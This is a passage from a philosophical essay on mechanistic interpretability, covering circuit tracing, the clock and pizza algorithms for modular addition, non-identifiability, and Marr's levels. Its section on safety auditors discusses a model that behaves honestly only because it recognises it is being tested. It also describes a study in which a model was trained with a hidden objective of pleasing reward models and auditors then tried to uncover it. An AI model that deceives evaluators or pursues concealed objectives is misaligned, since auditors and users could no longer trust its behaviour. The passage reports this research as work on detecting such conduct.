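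Their interventions mostly fit this account. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place, and the tens digit stayed the same. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, the model answered 91, while the same logic predicts 92.

More impressively, an explanation that began with one sum supported a precise intervention on a very different text. The last-digit feature is also active when the model predicts the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because the year depends on the volume number and the journal's age. Replacing that feature with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

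Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their published cases as successes, not as a fair sample. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The researchers can make the replacement match the original on any single prompt by adding back the difference between them, but they cannot interpret that difference. When they disturbed the original and the patched replacement in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later but increasingly different in the layers after that.

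The replacement model can also take different steps from the original. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another through successive layers. The version Ameisen and colleagues prefer collapses such chains into single features. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model works through the chain, the graph leaves those steps out.

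Attention is the largest omission. The graphs show which information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. For an induction head, they would leave out the search in step 2, which is most of the explanation.

Anthropic later released its tools for use on other companies' open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Neuronpedia, which hosts a viewer for the graphs, reports replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

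### A part of the system or the whole

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that safety requires knowing how a system works as a whole, because nobody can test every input in advance. Like Zednik, they start from Humphreys' definition of opacity, but they object that explainable AI mostly applies single methods to single questions. Their example is CLIP, an image model that could mistake an apple labeled "phone" for a phone. A heatmap could highlight the label without explaining why it mattered. Researchers traced the mistake to units inside the model that respond to both pictures and text.

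Kästner and Crook's main case is a circuit that detects curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but the researchers who traced it could describe it in a few sentences. Units that detect simple edges feed units that detect lines and early curves, which feed units that detect full curves. The researchers tested the units on artificial images to check that they weren't just recognising certain curved objects. Then they set the weights of a new network by hand, following their description, and it responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, meaning that the description would probably have failed it if it were false.

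This test is more demanding than ablation because it shows that the described steps are enough to detect curves. But it covers one ability in the first five layers of an image classifier, and extending it to a whole system is still a hope.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think the hope is misplaced. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can grasp might take a paragraph. If a paragraph were enough, a far smaller model should have been able to do the job. A short explanation will leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

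They also think the field has achieved little in more than a decade. DeepMind researchers spent months studying how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla performed one task, and the units they identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers announced they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. The autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

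The argument from size is a good reason to doubt that a paragraph could explain a whole language model. It is less convincing about a single ability, because a network can be much larger than the rule it has learned, as the curve circuit shows. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because an explanation has to predict behaviour broadly, and a method that works on a quarter of prompts falls far short of that.

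DeepMind's result is less direct evidence about algorithms. A simple classifier can detect harmful intent without revealing what the model does with that information, so a sparse autoencoder that detects it less accurately may still describe the model correctly. But if the autoencoder's features were the states the model actually uses, we would expect them to do better.

In response to worries about the size of networks, Kästner and Crook argue that the same patterns recur throughout a network, so there is less to explain than the number of parameters suggests, and that researchers can automate some of the work. They add that engineers can choose to build systems that are easier to study. Some researchers do this by training networks in which most weights are zero, to make the circuits smaller. Designing systems to be easier to study falls outside Zednik's framework, which concerns the explanation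 of finished systems.

### Two ways to add on a clock

A how-answer is easier to judge when the task is small enough for researchers to describe the network almost completely. One popular task is modular addition, which works like a 12-hour clock, where five hours after 9 is 2.

A network can add 9 and 5 on a 12-hour clock by rotation. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2.

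Researchers who studied networks trained on such sums found this algorithm. A second group, which named it the "clock", changed the training settings and found networks with a different algorithm, the "pizza". McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, set out the difference. Both algorithms place the numbers *a* and *b* on a circle of *n* positions:

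E_*a* = (cos 2π*a*/*n*, sin 2π*a*/*n*), E_*b* = (cos 2π*b*/*n*, sin 2π*b*/*n*)

The clock then computes the point for the sum, (cos 2π(*a*+*b*)/*n*, sin 2π(*a*+*b*)/*n*). The pizza computes the average, ½(E_*a* + E_*b*). For 9 and 5, the average lies halfway out from the centre in the direction of 7 o'clock, or 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, or 2 o'clock, so the answer is again 2. For 3 and 9, the average falls on the centre and has no direction, so one circle is not enough. In practice, networks use several circles, with the numbers arranged differently on each.

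Both algorithms compute the same function *f* through different intermediate states. An engineer who expected the clock algorithm and looked for the rotated point just after the attention heads would find an average there instead. Some networks contain both algorithms.

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which finds a number from its remainders. For example, 9 + 5 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 3 or 4, and 2 is the only hour that does the same. The networks use a looser method, in which units on each circle respond to a group of neighbouring numbers that includes the answer, and combining the circles identifies it. The researchers predicted that the number of circles grows only with the logarithm of *n*, and confirmed this in networks of several designs.

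Zednik requires a description more abstract than single weights but doesn't specify how much more, so his requirements don't settle whether the earlier researchers found two algorithms or one. The unified account is better for predicting what a new network will learn, but someone who wants to alter a particular network still needs to know whether it rotates or averages.

### Many explanations of one network

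The clock and pizza algorithms fit the evidence from different circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation even for the same circuit. They call the failure to single out one explanation non-identifiability.

Researchers trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be computed in several ways that use different intermediate values. One way is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". The network was small enough for the researchers to search exhaustively for explanations instead of stopping at the first that worked.

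They first looked for circuits and found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates, which makes more than 45,000 explanations. They then started from candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, as in causal abstraction. They tried only two algorithms, and both passed. There were 159 ways of matching them to the network's activations, all with perfect scores when activations were exchanged between runs.

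The median number of explanations from the circuit search rose from 38 in networks with hidden layers of two units to 910,000 in networks with hidden layers of five, and no network had exactly one explanation.

Méloux and colleagues found incompatible explanations that match both a network's behaviour and the results of interventions on it. This is awkward for Budding and Zednik, who rejected decision trees because a tree can match a network's behaviour without describing what happens inside. Causal abstraction was supposed to do better. Zednik accepts several explanations of one system at different levels, but this doesn't remove the difficulty, because Méloux and colleagues compared explanations with the same purpose and the same degree of abstraction.

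One could reply that large models leave less room for competing explanations. When the researchers trained a network on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations did fall, though with no clear further decline beyond four functions. But they also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They accept that language models may be different, and say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

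The other reply is that an explanation need not be unique to be useful. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities and make the same predictions. An explanation that lets an engineer predict and control a network is still useful if a rival explanation does so equally well.

That reply works for a repair that the engineer can test, but it is less reassuring about situations that nobody has tried. XOR has only four basic inputs, so testing an explanation on all of them leaves little room for error. For a language model, two explanations could agree on every test so far and disagree about the next prompt, so an engineer would need a reason to prefer one before relying on it. Méloux and colleagues found in their experiments that choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. They suggest also requiring an explanation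 to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

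## What counts as implementation, and who can use the answers

Suppose researchers report that head 5 in layer 6 of a language model is an induction head. An engineer needs this location to ablate or edit the head. By Zednik's definition, the location doesn't answer a where-question, because it doesn't identify a physical component. Many others who apply Marr's levels to neural networks would count it as an answer, because they place the implementational level inside the network.

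### Hardware or network

Zednik uses "implementation" to mean hardware. On his view, finding a feature detector therefore answers a where-question only if the detector consists of a few units built into a neuromorphic chip. An ordinary graphics chip uses the same circuitry to compute one layer after another, so no unit has its own part of the chip. He notes that even in brains, the steps of a process rarely match physical structures one to one.

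*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* instead lists units, attention heads, weights and layers as the parts that matter at the implementational level. It classifies finding out what a unit responds to, or ablating it, as implementational work, and decoding and sparse autoencoders as algorithmic. For example, it is an implementational claim that certain units encode whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and an algorithmic claim that the model finds the subject, determines its number and then chooses the matching verb. But the paper also explains the levels using Marr's cash register, whose implementation consists of mechanical parts or silicon.

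Holtzman and Tan (2025) also switch between the two readings in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*. They define implementation as physical realisation, then write that mechanistic interpretability "shines at the implementation level" because it reveals how weights and activations carry out particular functions. One of their examples is the discovery of how small networks do modular addition, but the method those networks use is surely an algorithm. They add, though, that such research can in principle reach the algorithmic level.

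The disagreement is clearest over the complete record of a network's calculation for a single input. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that this record always exists and amounts to a formal proof that *f*(*x*) = *y* for input *x* and output *y*. They call it a trivial explanation at the implementational level because it is neither concise nor illuminating. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) instead treats almost the same thing, the network's pass from input to output, as a trivial *algorithm*.

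Ayonrinde and Jaburi define implementation to include both the network's matrix multiplications and the hardware that performs them. The definition in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* is similarly broad and refers to "a physical or software medium". *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) sorts explainable AI research by Marr's levels but sensibly says that the sorting is only rough.

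### A head that changes chips

Suppose a company now moves the model to different chips. The weights of head 5 in layer 6 are then stored in different memory, perhaps in another country. The head's outputs may change very slightly, because chips can round numbers differently, but its address stays the same. An engineer can therefore use the address to identify which part of the network to ablate, but a technician can't use it to find which component to replace, nor can a lawyer use it to work out whose data protection law applies.

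The layer number also carries some information about the algorithm. An induction head relies on the output of an earlier head, so it has to be in a later layer. The head number is only a label, since swapping heads 5 and 9 within the layer, along with all their weights, would not change the function the model computes.

The same description can count as implementation when compared with an algorithm and as an algorithm when compared with hardware. For example, the induction algorithm finds what followed the last "Durs" and copies it. The attention head and its weights implement that algorithm, and another model could use a different head. But the head's matrix multiplications are also an algorithm relative to the chips, because many kinds of hardware could carry them out.

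Marr's four-level scheme of 1976 allowed for this by putting mechanisms and hardware at separate levels. Under that scheme, an attention head would be a mechanism and the chip its hardware. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) return to four levels in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, but their extra level is a list of basic operations. They place heads and layers at the implementational level and call the network a "virtual substrate".

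The dispute is therefore partly about words, but it affects how one judges a result. Suppose researchers ablate a model's attention heads and report the ten that a task depends on. On the network reading, this is an implementational finding. On Zednik's reading, it does not answer the where-question, and it will not answer the how-question until the researchers say what each head computes and passes on. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a similar standard for algorithmic explanations, whose intermediate values must closely match the network's activations at each layer. It would be clearer to speak of a *network address* and a *physical location*, and to treat neither as a substitute for describing the steps of the computation.

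### When an address is not enough

Vilas and colleagues complain that many studies stop once they have found where in a model something happens. They want findings at each level to constrain the others, and they use factual recall as their example.

- **The task.** A fact consists of a subject, a relation and an attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris). Given the first two, the model has to supply the third.
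- **A possible algorithm.** The model raises the scores of attributes associated with France, of those associated with capitals, and of those associated with the two together. It then combines the scores and picks the highest.
- **A basic operation.** Each score could come from a key-value memory, in which a "key" detects a pattern in the input and a "value" adds the information that goes with it.
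- **The implementation.** Both attention layers and the ordinary layers of units between them can work as key-value memories, so researchers know where to look.

If the network's design could not carry out one of these steps, researchers would have to revise the algorithm. The algorithm also suggests what to look for in each layer, which matters when researchers try to repair a model. Earlier research had traced factual information to the middle layers of a GPT model, but a later study found that knowing where a fact was did not guarantee that changing those layers would edit it. Vilas and colleagues suspect that researchers had misunderstood what the layers do because nobody had spelled out step by step how the model produces its answer.

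Even if an engineer correctly locates the component responsible for a fault, changing it may not fix the fault. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* notes that networks can sometimes compensate for a change to one of their components.

### What a safety auditor needs to know

Circuit explanations are most obviously useful to creators, who can act on them directly. Their use to examiners is less clear, because Zednik assigns examiners why-questions in his main discussion, where-questions when they deal with laws on exporting data, and how-questions in his conclusion. Safety auditors are examiners too, since Tomsett and colleagues include safety testing in their definition of the role.

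Examiners can answer some why-questions from behaviour alone. To test a loan system for discrimination, a regulator can change an applicant's place of birth and see whether the risk score changes. Holtzman and Tan describe a similar inference about a language model that could handle shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model did well with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, and much worse with others. This suggests that the ability depends on which shifts were common in the training data.

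A safety auditor may have to judge whether a model would deceive its users in an untested situation. Two models might answer honestly in every test, one because it reports whatever it represents as true, the other because it has recognised the test. Their outputs so far are identical, so only their intermediate states can distinguish them. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* uses deception as its main example. Its algorithmic questions, which this auditor would also ask, are how the model represents the truth and an intention to deceive, and whether one algorithm or several produce its deceptions. For safety auditors, Zednik's conclusion is therefore more accurate than his main discussion.

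Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a related point about trusting an AI that recommends a stock. Its record of good predictions is one reason to believe it, but a much weaker one if the AI might be trying to mislead the user. The user would then want to know what the recommendation is based on.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues staged an audit of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models, the systems that score answers during training, would rate highly. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about this objective. Three discovered it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team had no access to the weights or the training data.

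Because the organisers had planted the objective, they could check the teams' answers. Vilas and colleagues recommend testing methods this way, on systems whose design is already known. But the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so the result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. Their findings were also closer to a why-answer than a how-answer, because they learned what the model was tracking without having to trace every step of how it did so.

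Mechanistic interpretability is also of limited use to auditors because it explains only the model, and the product people use may combine that model with search tools, hidden instructions or other models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that an explanation of the model alone may be little help in understanding what the product does.

### Labels and expert witnesses

At the end of his paper, Zednik suggests that explainable AI could simplify a system mathematically, as cognitive science does, without specifying what each variable stands for. The difficulty, he acknowledges, is that laypeople can manage without understanding the processes behind vision but need to know why a bank has refused them a loan. He suggests that society may have to rely on experts, as courts rely on expert witnesses.

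Researchers who work with sparse dictionaries usually take the opposite approach. They look at the inputs that activate a feature and label it in words, such as "the sum ends in 5". Labels make a graph of many features readable, but they bring in human assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every explanation relies on such assumptions. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder already assumes that the network represents features as directions and that only a few are active at once.

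They also worry about "alien concepts", which a model relies on but nobody could translate into human terms. They think it is unclear how mechanistic interpretability could proceed if a model used many of these. But they conjecture that important alien concepts are rare or absent, and leave the arguments for later work.

Zednik's suggestion removes part of this worry. The intermediate states of a network that does modular addition are points on circles. They do not represent any familiar object, but a mathematician can describe them exactly and an engineer can change them. So a state without an everyday name can still be part of a good how-answer. The suggestion would not help with a truly alien concept, because the experts would not understand it either.

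An expert witness has to put the mathematics into words for the court, and so has to rely on labels again. If the witness says that a "foolhardy" feature raised an applicant's risk score, the judge may take the word in its ordinary sense, even though the feature responds to something that only partly overlaps with foolhardiness. A careful witness would also report how well the label predicts the feature's activity and how the score changed when researchers suppressed the feature. Even then, because of non-identifiability, two honest witnesses could offer incompatible explanations that had passed the same tests.

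The witness also needs access to the system's data structures, which in Zednik's view belong to the company. His proposal therefore works only if a court or regulator can make the company give an expert access to them.

### Kasirzadeh's objection

In *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, Kasirzadeh (2021) objects that Zednik matches techniques to what people need to know, and so leaves out the social and ethical values by which they judge an explanation. Kasirzadeh adds that Zednik's six roles exclude ethicists, policy-makers and social scientists.

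The main example is Nora, a competent job applicant whom a hiring algorithm rejects. Suppose the algorithm uses gender, and the explanation for her rejection is that she is a woman. This explanation is true and Nora can understand it, but Kasirzadeh denies that it is good, because the system should not have used gender. In another version, Nora has overcome extremely difficult circumstances. Her society thinks this matters for the job, but it cannot be derived from the four features that the algorithm considers. An explanation in terms of those features would then be unacceptable, even if it were accurate.

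Zednik could best reply by distinguishing between explaining a decision and justifying it. If Nora was rejected because of her gender, her gender explains the decision without justifying it, and she needs that explanation to challenge the decision. Zednik assigns why-questions to examiners partly so that they can detect this kind of discrimination. He also partly answers the concern about missing stakeholders by mentioning examiners who develop legislation.

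This reply is less effective when the fault lies in a choice people made before training. Kasirzadeh cites research on systems for allocating scarce health care, which harmed Black patients when they measured the benefit of care by predicted costs. An answer to Zednik's why-question could correctly state that the outputs track costs, but it would not show who chose that measure, what the alternatives were or whether the choice was defensible. Kasirzadeh therefore wants explanations to cover the choice of features, the training data and the quantity the system optimises. Zednik's four questions concern a system's operation and mostly leave out these facts about its design.

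Values also affect the how-answers that engineers use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that how precise an explanation should be depends on its purpose, since a rough one may be enough to steer a model, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a much more exact one. An auditor who accepts an explanation has to decide how much error to tolerate, and that depends on who would be harmed if the explanation were wrong.
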